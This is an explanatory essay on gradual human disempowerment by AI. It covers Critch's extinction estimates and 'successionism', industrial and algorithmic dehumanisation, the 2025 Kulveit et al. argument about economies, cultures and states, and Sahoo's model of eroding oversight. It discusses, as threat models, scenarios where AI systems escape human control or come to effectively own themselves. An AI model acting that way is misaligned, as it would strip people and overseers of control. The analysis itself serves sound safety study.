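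Carl Shulman, who had also criticised Christiano's scenario, argued that governments would intervene. He thought a handful of them could force a slowdown because they controlled so much of the world economy. In 2021, the United States and its allies in NATO and Japan produced over $40 trillion of a world total that he put at more than $130 trillion, and China produced over $14 trillion. Governments had also regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. Shulman expected leaders to act if their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them that everyone, including the leaders, was about to die. He allowed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

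Critch estimated at least a 10% chance this century that two or more societies would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3%. In 2024, in the discussion of *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, he gave a much higher estimate, an 85% chance of extinction within about 25 years.

One commenter described a case in which alignment might not be enough. Two governments let AI systems handle military threats, wrongly believing that the systems are good at it. The systems sincerely advise their leaders to commit to massive retaliation, and a crisis then leads to a war that nobody can stop. Shulman replied that an AI capable enough to be given such power should also be able to forecast the danger. That is plausible, but leaders might trust a system because it had done well at other tasks,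 and an honest system can still overestimate its own ability.

Rohin Shah concluded that the story needs both kinds of failure and would no longer seem very plausible if people fixed either one. Critch agreed. Shah still guessed that technical researchers would do more good by working on alignment, but he thought their own interests should matter more than this difference when they chose a topic.

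### What the story depends on

Some harm has to fall on people who have no say in the decision that causes it, which economists call an *externality*. Suppose a factory would earn $1 million for a company's 1,000 shareholders while doing $100 million of damage to air and water, spread evenly over 8 billion people. Each shareholder gains $1,000 and loses 1.25 cents, so even a perfectly aligned company would build the factory. If 100,000 companies do the same, each with different shareholders, each person loses $1,250, and the shareholders are each $250 worse off than if no company had built a factory.

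This partly answers Christiano. No company acts against its own shareholders, but together the companies make all the shareholders poorer. However, the shareholders would all gain from a limit on factories, and their AI systems could help them negotiate one. The damage would continue only if governments did not impose a limit and the shareholders did not agree on one.

The scenario also requires governments to stay weak for a long time. In Critch's first version, they stay weak because records are missing, but governments with trustworthy AI could use it to audit the companies. His version with cooperative banks is more convincing because governments understand much of what is happening and relax their rules to compete for business. Countries do compete this way over tax, but far less is at stake there than human survival. The scenario is most plausible if the damage is hard to recognise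 until people can no longer do without the companies.

People could suffer even if humans still owned every company. If a small minority owned them all, the companies could serve those owners faithfully while everyone else lost their income. This would be terrible, but the owners would still want food and clean air, and their companies would have good reason to supply them. Humanity could die out only if the owners also lost control of the companies or failed to agree on a way to save themselves. People might lose control because the AI systems were misaligned, or because some automated organisations never had human owners, as might happen in Critch's fastest version.

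Critch and Russell concentrate on regulation. They propose regulating algorithms somewhat like food and drugs. Regulators test food for lead because small amounts can slowly damage people's mental health, even though nobody can detect it in a single meal. Critch and Russell also want at least one institution to monitor how automated systems interact across the world, since the danger might not be visible inside any single company. The institution would also judge whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated economy. Legal powers alone wouldn't be enough if people had come to depend on that economy to survive. Critch and Russell compare humanity to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can't digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees to survive.

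## Dehumanisation by industrial systems

Writers on industry use "dehumanisation" in an economic sense and an everyday sense. In the economic sense, people disappear from industry as both workers and customers. For example, a factory might employ nobody and sell all its robots to automated mines. In the everyday sense, people are still there, but an organisation treats them as interchangeable parts. A call-centre worker might have to read from a script while software times her pauses, and her callers might have to choose one of five menu options even if none fits their problem.

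An organisation can dehumanise people by replacing them or by treating them badly, and it can do one without the other. A factory run entirely by robots has no workers to mistreat. A call centre may treat its staff badly but be unable to run without them, so they could still strike.

### Critch's forecast

Critch, whose 2021 scenario described companies that no longer need people, returned to the economic sense of dehumanisation in an October 2024 essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He wrote it mainly for effective altruists, a community that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do every kind of human work, would most likely arrive before the end of 2029. He estimated the chance of human extinction by two routes.

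| | Early loss of control | Industrial dehumanisation |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | People lose control of one of the first AGI systems | People keep control at first but gradually cede the Earth to AGI |
| Probability of extinction | 35% | A further 50% |
| When extinction most likely becomes unavoidable | Before 2030 (28 of the 35 points) | 2030 to 2040 (40 of the 50 points) |
| When the last people would then die | Before 2040 | 2040 to 2050 |

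On the slow route, people die from pollution, exhausted resources, war, or all of these. The two figures add up to 85%, leaving a 15% chance of survival.

Critch's figures give people a 65% chance of getting past the early danger, and a 50% chance of getting past it and then going extinct by the slow route. If safety researchers could guarantee that nobody would lose control of the first systems, and nothing else changed, his figures would still imply about a 77% chance of extinction (50/65). This is why he thought the slow route deserved far more attention than it was getting.

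Critch doesn't derive any of these numbers from a model. He says that his AGI forecast comes from years of research and forecasting practice, which he can't convey briefly, and that he doesn't expect debate to change it. He asks readers to treat the 85% as a danger they can reduce. A month later, in the Doom Debates podcast episode *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), his estimate was still 85%, and he still thought people would probably avoid a runaway superintelligence but die out more slowly.

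Critch's estimate is high even among people who worry about AI. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Few of those estimates have a more rigorous basis than his, so the comparison doesn't show that he is wrong.

### Why some people would accept it

In 2021 Critch had relied mostly on competition to explain why companies would stop serving people, and Christiano had asked why a company with well-aligned AI would act against its shareholders. The 2024 essay suggests a new reason, that some of the people in charge wouldn't mind. Critch expects 1–10% of humans to knowingly tolerate the process. They would grow more powerful as it went on, until they too died and AI systems replaced them.

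He calls their attitude *successionism*. A successionist doesn't merely think that AI systems might count as a new species. He or she foresees that they will bring about human extinction within our lifetimes, and accepts it. Critch lists six attitudes that can lead there:

- *Egoism or tribalism*: people who expect to die anyway may put their own goals, or their group's, ahead of humanity. Critch compares them to tobacco companies that get rich by making others ill.
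- *Shortsightedness*: people may fixate on a goal and ignore what happens after they reach it, like oil executives who do nothing about global warming.
- *Misanthropy*: some people think humanity is harmful and deserves punishment, for example for what it has done to the environment.
- *Sacrificial transhumanism*: some would give up humanity to bring about a future of enhanced or artificial beings.
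- *Sacrificial romanticism*: someone who loves an AI system may come to see dying for it, or even the death of all humans, as beautiful.
- *"AI parentism"*: people who regard AI systems as humanity's children may conclude that the parents should make way for them.

A commenter suggested adding people who come to believe that AI systems deserve moral concern, and who might give up too much out of kindness. The commenter pointed out that this belief might be correct.

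Successionists wouldn't have to share motives to work together. Suppose an investor wants quick returns, an engineer thinks of the company's AI as her child, and a founder despises people. They could build the same automated mining company without discussing their reasons. Critch expects such people to form temporary alliances and provide cover for one another.

But the list is broader than the definition. An oil executive who ignores global warming has avoided thinking about the harm, rather than foreseen human extinction and accepted it. If successionism includes people like him, it is probably common, but many of them would change course once they believed that they and their children were about to die. People who knowingly accept extinction would be much harder to dissuade, but there are presumably far fewer of them. Critch's argument depends on a group that is large or powerful enough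 to matter and that won't change its mind when the danger becomes obvious.

His evidence is conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. From these he judges that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel fine about causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. He didn't ask these colleagues a standard set of questions, and people who say shocking things at work may never act on them. AI developers are also a small and unusual group, so we can infer little from their views about what 1–10% of humans would tolerate.

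The developers may still matter most. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, but with ordinary jobs and incomes, they would have little say over how companies used AI. A few successionists running the largest AI companies could have far more influence. The essay doesn't address how common the attitude is among people in such positions.

It is also hard to infer from what they say in public. In Fast Company's *Can AI be humane?*, an interview about Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered a question about the energy needed to train AI by pointing out that it also takes 20 years of food, energy and water to train a human. Raskin thinks this comparison implicitly raises the question of whether people or AI systems deserve those resources more. But someone can compare the resources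 each requires without wanting AI to replace anyone.

### Why obedient AI wouldn't prevent it

Critch is glad that researchers are working on intent alignment, which he calls obedience, because it addresses much of the early danger. But an obedient system will also help a user who doesn't care whether humanity survives. If the owner of the mining company tells it to expand the company as fast as possible and sell only to robot manufacturers, it will. It might warn her that the mine is poisoning a river, and she might tell it to carry on.

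Critch describes the result as a shift from the *human economy* to the *machine economy*. The machine economy consists roughly of the industries in his earlier diagram, which make and maintain machines. The human economy consists of industries such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment, which serve people but not machines. It doesn't matter who does the work, so a hospital staffed entirely by robots would belong to the human economy if its patients were people.

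Many industries serve both people and machines, so the shift could begin without anyone losing anything. Suppose a power company sells 80 units of electricity to homes and 20 to data centres. Ten years later it sells 300 units, and homes still buy 80, but their share of sales has fallen from 80% to about 27%. If the company then has to choose between building a power line to a suburb and building one to a data centre, it has less commercial reason than before to choose the suburb.

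This is still far from extinction, which would require households to lose electricity they already had, and other necessities, while nobody with the power to protect them did so. Critch relies on successionists for that last step.

Raskin has a similar worry that doesn't depend on successionists. In the Fast Company interview, he describes AI as capital that reinvests in more capital and no longer depends on labour, and he predicts an "antihuman future". He blames market incentives, which he thinks have already led social media companies to pursue engagement at the expense of users' wellbeing. If he is right, even people who like humanity could build the machine economy, so changing successionists' minds would not be enough to prevent it. But he would then need to answer Christiano's question about shareholders.

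### Would something faster happen first?

One commenter on Critch's essay expected that, even if people solved the control problem, someone would kill everyone quickly, on purpose or by accident, long before industry gradually displaced them. The commenter thought technology good enough to run an economy without people would probably also make it much easier to attack than to defend.

Critch agreed about the next ten years. If everyone were dead by 2035, he thought loss of control would be the most likely cause. His 35% estimate includes cases where an AI system escapes control and then builds an economy without people. The 50% covers only futures in which people die out by about 2050 without such a loss of control.

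This shows that he hadn't counted any future twice, but it doesn't explain how people would survive the 2030s with such dangerous technology. His estimate for the slow route also includes deaths from armed conflict. If two governments fought a war in 2038 with perfectly obedient weapons and killed everyone, the deaths could presumably fall under the 50%. Part of the slow route might then be quite sudden, and treaties on weapons might do more to prevent that part than a larger healthcare industry.

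Other commenters disagreed about whether people would get past the early danger. One thought that governments could fairly easily prevent an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, if people were frightened enough, and that people probably would be. Another replied that the leaders of the big AI companies were excited about an intelligence explosion and trying to cause one. Critch wanted governments to permit a broad range of AI uses but strictly prohibit uncontrolled intelligence explosions driven by fully automated AI research. If such a ban works, the slow route becomes more likely, because humanity is more likely to survive long enough for it to happen.

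### Could people keep the rules on their side?

Critch hopes that humanity can act as a special interest group and keep laws in its favour, as some industries do now. The commenter who expected a faster disaster also asked how people could do this without any economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that people must almost by definition keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He chose healthcare partly because people still influence it as its final customers.

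His answer means that the remedy has to work before people lose their power, since it can't restore it afterwards. Another commenter thought that even an early start would fail, because machines can expand much faster than anything made for humans. Suppose the human and machine economies start out equal, and the human one grows by 5% a year while the machine one grows by 30%. The human economy makes up about 11% of the total after ten years and 1.4% after twenty, even though by then it has grown to more than two and a half times its original size.

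A small industry can have a lot of political influence. Farmers in many rich countries earn only a few per cent of national income, but they win large subsidies and trade protection because they vote, other voters sympathise with them, and everyone needs food. Human industries might keep similar advantages in a mostly automated economy if people still controlled elections and the police. The commenter's point about scale therefore matters most if economic power eventually turns into political power, which Critch's remedy is supposed to prevent.

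### Wouldn't most powerful people object?

Another objection is that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power. The commenter who raised it argues that these people could stop the process, but might not agree that extinction was coming or know which policies would prevent it. AI could help with both problems, because if AGI existed for many years while humanity drifted towards extinction, people could use it throughout that time for better forecasts and advice.

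This is similar to Shulman's argument that governments with honest AI advisers would intervene. It also exposes a gap in Critch's case, because he doesn't explain why the 90–99% of people who aren't successionists would fail to stop the rest, despite having obedient AI systems of their own. His best answer is probably that successionists can hide their motives and work with people who have more ordinary ones, so opponents may not know whom to stop until it is too late. But people can see that a factory is poisoning a river without knowing its owner's motives.

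Public opposition doesn't always lead to action. Raskin mentions a poll in which only 5% of Americans thought that developing AI as fast as possible without regulation was good, yet he says companies are doing this. He is more encouraged by *The Day After*, a television film from the early 1980s about the aftermath of a nuclear war, which about 100 million Americans watched. Raskin thinks it helped make arms control possible, because viewers learned what nuclear war would be like and knew that everyone else had learned it too. One film can't have done this alone, but it illustrates how people who already dislike a danger might come to act on it together.

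### Critch's remedy

Critch proposes three ways to resist successionism. Social movements could celebrate humanity and help people enjoy their lives. Governments could require human involvement in industry, for example to ensure that a person is always accountable. Entrepreneurs could strengthen industries that serve only people. He concentrates on business because he thinks effective altruists neglect it. Successful companies could also lobby for these laws and pay for social events. He points out that the release of ChatGPT did far more to make people take AI seriously than all the earlier reports and arguments.

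He gives several reasons for choosing healthcare:

- It does good immediately, so the work is worthwhile even if humanity later dies out.
- Doctors have to help patients while respecting their choices, which makes medicine a good place to find out what it means for AI to take care of people.
- Better hospitals in China would alarm the United States less than better schools or entertainment, which could spread propaganda, and the same is true in reverse.
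- He hopes that a precise account of health could apply to families, companies and whole civilisations as well as to bodies.

Critch also runs a healthcare company, HealthcareAgents, which he founded with Jaan Tallinn and Nick Hay. Patients can hire it to collect their medical records, research health questions and help them prepare for appointments. He says openly that the company is one of his reasons. His argument calls for some care because it concludes that people should build businesses like his, though the fact that he might profit from it doesn't make it wrong.

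A large healthcare industry would benefit from having living customers, but its interests wouldn't fully match those of patients. A hospital that charges for each treatment can earn more when people are ill, so it might not oppose a factory that gives them asthma. Hospitals also need customers who can pay. If most people lost their incomes, hospitals would depend on money from governments or the owners of the machine economy, and would have reason to side with whoever was paying. Critch wants companies that grow by helping people, which he says excludes social media companies that profit from conflict. But a company can belong to the human economy without meeting this standard.

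Several commenters found the proposal too vague to assess. One said the balance between industries that serve humans and industries that serve AI was described at "a suspiciously high level of abstraction" and expected that working out the details would reveal a flaw. Another later wrote that the essay didn't make a full case for its remedy.

One more concrete suggestion was for governments to reserve more tasks for people with professional qualifications and refuse to qualify machines. Many laws already allow only a qualified person to audit a company's accounts or prescribe certain drugs. The commenter who suggested this accepted that it would slow growth in the short term. Such a law would put no company at a disadvantage, unlike the voluntary check in the freight example, but it wouldn't achieve much if the qualified person simply signed whatever the software produced.

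### People as interchangeable parts

Even if Critch's remedy succeeded and healthcare kept growing, patients might not feel that anyone was caring for them. A hospital can serve only humans and still rush them through like parcels. In everyday use, "dehumanisation" refers to this sort of treatment, and people worried about it long before AI.

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, discussed dehumanisation in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. He argued that modern societies increasingly organise life by calculation and general rules, a process known as *rationalisation*. By its own standards, a bureaucracy works best when officials keep love, hatred and all other personal feelings out of their decisions, which Weber described as dehumanised. He also saw why people might want this, since officials who ignore a person's troubles may also ignore their family's wealth.

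The French thinker Jacques Ellul went further in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used the word *technique* for any method rationally designed to be as efficient as possible, including methods of managing staff. Ellul argued that once people know which method is most efficient, they adopt it almost automatically. Critch similarly expects competition to produce the same outcome whoever runs the companies. Ellul's version is too sweeping, since people do refuse efficient methods. Many countries, for example, ban child labour even where employers would find it profitable.

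Nick Haslam's 2006 review, *Dehumanization*, separates two ways of denying someone's humanity. People may liken others to animals, seeing them as coarse, irrational or lacking self-control, as racist propaganda often does. In *mechanistic dehumanisation*, they liken others to machines, seeing them as cold, passive, interchangeable and lacking depth. This can happen without hatred, since a surgeon who calls a patient "the gall bladder in bed six" may have nothing against him.

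### When software does the managing

*Algorithmic management* means using software to do parts of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting the pace or rating workers. It can encourage mechanistic dehumanisation because the software acts on whatever the employer records, and employers mostly record what is easy to measure.

A hypothetical agency sends carers to elderly people's homes. One carer sees eight clients a day for 45 minutes each. The agency's software records whether she has given them their medicine, washed them and made lunch. These tasks take 25 minutes per client, and she spends the other 20 minutes talking to them. The software calculates that she could do the recorded tasks in less time, cuts each visit to 30 minutes and gives her four more clients. By the agency's measure, she now does 50% more work. Each of the original clients still gets medicine, a wash and lunch,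 but only five minutes of conversation.

We would expect this from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because the software's goal leaves out conversation. The software might also send whichever carer is nearest, since all carers are equivalent in its records. A client who had spent a year getting to know one carer would then see several strangers a week, and the agency would come to treat both carers and clients as interchangeable.

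This kind of dehumanisation doesn't require AI. Factory managers were timing workers with stopwatches over a century ago, and a care agency could shorten visits with a spreadsheet. AI makes it cheaper to monitor every visit and adjust every schedule daily. But an agency could also use the same software to keep each client with the same carer, or to leave 20 minutes free for conversation. The outcome depends mostly on the agency's priorities and on who can change them.

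### Human workers in a hurry

The sociologist Allison Pugh thinks public debate has largely missed this problem. In *The last human job*, a 2025 talk at the London School of Economics, she says that critics of AI usually warn about lost jobs, bias and surveillance. She is more worried about a "depersonalisation crisis", in which machines are available to spend time with people while human workers are too rushed by industrial schedules to do so.

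Her 2024 book of the same name draws on interviews and observation in jobs such as medicine, teaching, therapy and chaplaincy. These jobs depend on what she calls *connective labour*, understanding another person and making that person feel understood. A teacher does it when she notices that a quiet boy hasn't slept and asks him about it. Her school's records are unlikely to show this, so if she stops because the school has given her more pupils and more forms to fill in, the school may not notice. Fieldwork of this kind is good for learning how such work happens and what gets in its way, but it can't measure how much of a country's loneliness comes from hurried doctors and teachers.

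Pugh's contrast suggests how everyday dehumanisation could lead to the economic kind. A chatbot that will listen for an hour may seem better than a doctor who has seven minutes for a patient and spends four of them typing. It might not have compared so well with a doctor who had half an hour. Employers also find it easier to automate a job after they have reduced it to a script. For example, a call centre has much less reason to employ people if it forbids them to depart from the script.

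### What automation can improve

Automation can also make working life more humane. Software could write up a carer's notes, giving her more time with her clients. If a machine reads the call-centre script, nobody has to spend eight hours a day doing it. Few people would want to keep dangerous or humiliating jobs just so that humans could do them.

It can also bring help to people who had none. In the care agency example, four more people now get their medicine and a hot lunch. If they had been on a waiting list, they may be far better off, and it would be odd to tell them the agency should have protected other people's conversations instead. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may get useful advice from a chatbot, and a patient too nervous to question her doctor may benefit from a service like Critch's. AI companions may help lonely people, at least for a while.

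Whether people gain overall depends on what the technology replaces and on who gets the time it saves. If the agency is paid per visit, it will be tempted to use any time saved on notes to add a thirteenth client. Public funders could instead pay it to keep the same carer with each client, or carers could bargain for longer visits. The agency would have to take the carers' demands seriously as long as it needed them to do the work.

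Replacing call-centre workers with software would stop their employer from treating them like machines, with scripts and timed pauses. It would also end their wages and their power to strike, which could leave the employer with no reason to listen to them. They could be much better off if they had another source of income and another way to influence the companies and governments they depended on.

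## The 2025 argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry about call-centre workers, whose employer could stop listening once it no longer needed them, to companies, governments and cultures in general. Their argument has six steps:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and states, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
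2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also rely on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces people in these systems, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
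5. The systems affect each other, so a drift in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift together, people will lose the power to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Christiano had already described AI that pursues bad targets too well, and Critch had described companies that compete until they no longer need people. Kulveit and colleagues add the claim that institutions have served people so far because they needed people. Most of the argument depends on this claim.

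### What dependence does for people

A mining company might build a clinic because sick miners can't dig. The miners get the clinic without having to vote or campaign for it. If machines take over the digging, the company has no business reason to keep the clinic open, so the miners have to campaign for it. The same change makes campaigning harder, because they can no longer strike and have less money to give.

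Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate the influence they get automatically from being needed by institutions, because nobody has ever lived in a society without it. Even unkind institutions have had to keep their workers, soldiers and taxpayers alive and reasonably willing.

Institutions can look after people they don't need. Rich countries spend a great deal on retired people, who do little paid work, partly because retired people vote and partly because workers expect to retire too. This is a problem for the claim that states abandon people as soon as they stop being useful. But those states still need the workers who pay for the pensions, many of whom have retired parents. No state has yet reached the point of needing almost no one, so the best evidence comes from partial cases, such as governments that get most of their money from oil and need their citizens less than most governments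 do.

### The economy

People do most of the work and buying in today's economy. In the US, pay makes up about 60% of economic output and consumer spending about 70%. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. Someone using a calculator still had to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that kind of judgement as well, leaving people without more complex work to move into. As wages disappeared, people would have less to spend, and AI systems would also make more of the spending decisions, such as which suppliers a company uses.

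"Gradual Disempowerment" describes four pressures that would push companies in this direction. The most familiar is competition. If AI makes faster and better decisions about investment and supplies, a company that requires human approval for them falls behind, as the cautious freight company did in the earlier example.

AI is also easier to scale up than a human workforce. An accounting firm that wants to double its staff has to find qualified people, who each spent years in training. If it uses AI, it can run more copies as soon as it can pay for the computers, and the copies can work day and night.

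The third pressure comes from gaps in regulation. Employers have to follow rules on minimum wages and safety, and they often pay payroll taxes. If a clerk costs $50,000 in wages and $8,000 in payroll taxes, a company saves $3,000 by switching to software that costs $55,000, even though that is more than the clerk's wages. Kulveit and colleagues exaggerate when they write that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum", since companies that use it still have to obey data protection and liability laws, but the tax difference doesn't depend on that claim.

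Finally, people may stop investing in human skills before AI can replace those skills. A hospital that expects software to read all its scans in ten years has little reason to train new radiologists. If the software turns out to be worse than expected, the hospital may have to buy it anyway because too few radiologists are left.

These pressures are good reasons to expect companies to replace workers, but they don't explain why the companies would stop serving their owners. Christiano raised this objection to Critch, and critics of the 2025 paper have raised it again.

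### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas, habits and beliefs that spread from person to person, some more successfully than others. A recipe spreads because people like the food, while a chain letter spreads because it frightens them. Until now, every idea has needed people to carry it, which has limited the damage ideas could do. A belief that made a community much weaker tended to disappear along with the community as it lost out to its neighbours.

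The Shakers, for example, were a celibate Christian sect with several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and almost none today. A rule against having children can't last long unless its followers keep finding converts.

AI systems could remove this limit, because they can write, recommend and repeat ideas without being harmed by them. An ideology that told people to stop having children, or to stop defending themselves, could keep spreading no matter how few of its followers survived. AI could also test new versions of an idea much faster than people can learn to resist them. People took decades to become wary of spam and online propaganda, and they would have far less time to get used to persuasive fake videos or charming AI romantic partners.

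The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues say. People did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining, so it is a better example of machines preserving an idea than of an idea spreading without people.

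*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper, argues that people would keep control of culture as long as they had money. Even if AI produced every song and film, people would choose which ones to pay for. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy people whose lives were going well.

This could work when the harm is easy to see and people are free to avoid it. It works less well when people can't leave unless others do too, like the students who kept using TikTok although they would have paid for everyone to quit. The critic accepts that ideologies hostile to humans would face fewer obstacles once adopting them no longer made groups less productive. The two sides are fairly close on this point and disagree mostly about whether people will still have the money to decide what succeeds.

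### States

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that governments' need for taxes, soldiers and officials pushed rulers to become more responsive to the people they governed. States had to build schools if they wanted a skilled workforce, and had reason to extend political rights if they wanted a motivated army. According to Kulveit and colleagues, authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education for economic reasons, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

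Soldiers and police can restrain a government by refusing particular orders. They may also let someone overthrow it if it treats their families and neighbourhoods too badly. A general who wants troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that some of them may have relatives in it, but he wouldn't have this problem with armed drones. Better surveillance might also let the government stop a protest before it started.

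Officials and judges have a less visible kind of influence, because they decide how to apply the rules. A benefits officer may accept a late form from someone who has been in hospital. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, the rules could become so complicated that citizens needed AI to understand them.

Governments would have strong reasons to make these changes. They would fear falling behind rival countries, and they could run services more cheaply and consistently. If people could control AI officials, those officials also wouldn't take bribes or build up their own power bases. Some results would be welcome, including less crime and corruption.

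A government could limit its own power by programming its drones and administrative systems to refuse illegal orders, and they might do so more reliably than frightened soldiers. But whoever controlled the programming could remove the restriction, whereas no ruler has been able to remove soldiers' family ties to the public.

### How losing influence in one place weakens it elsewhere

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another can create a weakness elsewhere. In their example, companies stop paying wages, and voters tell the state to tax the companies and share out the money.

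In a hypothetical country, the government collects $400 billion a year, $300 billion of it from workers. AI companies then replace most of the workers, and voters sensibly choose to tax the companies and give every household an income. The government now collects $500 billion a year, only $20 billion of it from workers, and gives households $250 billion.

Nobody needs to be poorer at this point, but the balance of power has changed. Before, if a tenth of the workers had gone on strike for a year, the government would have lost about $30 billion, or 7.5% of its revenue. Now it would lose $2 billion, or 0.4%. An AI company that pays a fifth of the taxes not paid by workers could reduce revenue by $96 billion by moving abroad, so the government has much more reason to please the company. The government can also threaten to stop a household's payments, which it couldn't do when the household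 lived on wages.

The companies might then use the news feeds they run to persuade voters that higher taxes would ruin the country. Voters could ask the state to regulate the feeds, but then the government that paid their incomes would also have more say over what they read. They could also demand more referendums, but this would give more power to whoever shaped public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. But many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking, with help from doctors, courts and voters. The argument that harm from AI would be permanent depends on the claim that AI companies, unlike tobacco companies, might be able to do without those people.

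### From less influence to no protection

Relative disempowerment is the milder outcome, in which people stay well off. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with the cultures of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists now have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence over the countries they live in. Human culture might likewise flourish within a much larger machine culture. People would still vote, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

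The harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, could follow if the remaining protections failed one by one. As people's share of spending fell, companies would have less reason to maintain the farms, pipes and supply chains that only people use. AI-run businesses might also bid up the price of land and energy. If a household has $100 to spend and needs $30 for food, heating and rent, and its income grows by 2% a year while the cost of those necessities grows by 8%, then after 20 years it has $149 and needs $140 of it to survive. Two years later, it can no longer afford all of them, even if films, games and medical advice have been almost free throughout.

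In an ordinary democracy, the household would vote for help long before then, but Kulveit and colleagues think that by then the state might be pursuing its own survival and treating human involvement as a security risk. They compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, housed and fed by a system they neither understand nor influence. They argue that a global and permanent loss of control could plausibly end in extinction, because people need a lot of land, energy and other resources to live well.

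This is the least developed part of the argument. One reader wanted Kulveit and colleagues to provide more concrete scenarios and more support for their factual claims. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks which harmful activities, such as heavy pollution or ending food production, anyone would have a strong incentive to pursue, and how strong that incentive would be. Kulveit and colleagues give no estimates. In the household example, I chose growth rates that produced the bad result, which also depends on the household owning no land or shares that rise in value with prices.

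### Would owning capital protect people?

The best-known objection is to that last assumption. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, income in an economy without human workers would by default go to the people who own the companies, computers and land, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, people could make so many copies of them that competition would push those wages down to roughly the cost of running them. If AI systems somehow earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

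Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, agrees that people might live off their capital, and considers this close to the best outcome for humans. But he doesn't expect it to happen by default, even if people start out owning everything and the change is peaceful. He compares people to the landed aristocracy, which owned nearly all the capital before the Industrial Revolution and still lost its dominance to entrepreneurs.

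If the aristocrats' land starts as the only wealth, worth 100, and rises to 150 while other people build factories worth 850, the aristocrats become 50% richer but their share of all wealth falls to 15%. They could have kept a larger share by investing in factories, as some did. Investors today can do this more easily by buying a fund that holds shares in thousands of companies. But a fund that tracks existing companies may miss most of the growth if it happens in private firms, in other countries, or in kinds of property that don't exist yet.

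The comparison with the aristocracy supports a loss of relative influence much better than it supports destitution, since many aristocrats stayed rich. The people who displaced them were also human. For all of humanity to be displaced in the same way, AI systems would have to own the new wealth or control it so completely that legal ownership didn't matter. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, but they don't explain why competition would lead to this. Their critic repeats Christiano's point that owners can compete and still keep the proceeds.

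Even if people kept all the capital, most of them would have very little of it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that large fortunes grow faster than small ones, partly because rich people save more and can hire better money managers. The largest American university endowments, for instance, earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. If one family has $1 million that earns 6% a year and another has $10,000 that earns 3%, and neither spends any, the first family is 100 times as rich today and about 420 times as rich after 50 years, a gap that matters much more when nobody earns a wage.

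The critic accepts this, but concludes that the economic argument points to a great concentration of wealth among a few people, and that this is a different danger from all humans losing power.

### Would people still have their votes?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends a proposal for companies that AI systems would run and people would own. Each company could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, so that courts could always trace an AI system's actions to an owner. Some people worry that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment by accumulating wealth. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib respond that voters could redistribute that wealth.

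Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go to someone, quite possibly the few companies that develop AI, and that governments could tax these companies. High taxes can discourage people from working, but they might have less effect on AI systems, which may have no use for leisure. Voters could also ban AI from critical industries, or allow a company to grow only after it had proved trustworthy.

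These are sensible policies, but Kulveit and colleagues predict that elections will have less effect, not that anyone will abolish them. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to explain how their effect could shrink. AI-driven media draw attention to sudden crises, so governments move money and experts away from preventing slower problems. Careful human deliberation then seems too slow, so officials hand more decisions to AI, and their own skills decay from lack of use.

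A food safety agency might respond to each outbreak by moving inspectors to an emergency team and letting software plan the routine inspections. Ten years later, a minister could still reject the software's plan, but nobody left at the agency could write another. Sahoo adds that a formal system for objecting to AI decisions could make matters worse if it reassured people while almost every objection failed.

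Sahoo also presents a mathematical model. *C* stands for people's capacity to challenge AI recommendations, and *D* for the share of decisions they delegate. Each year,

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − 0.08*D*ₜ − 0.09),

where the model subtracts the 0.09 only in years when people leave their capacity unused. If they delegate everything and never practise, their capacity falls by 17% a year, and only about 6% of it remains after 15 years. With these settings, Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years. More cautious or more alarming settings give anything from 8 to 50 years.

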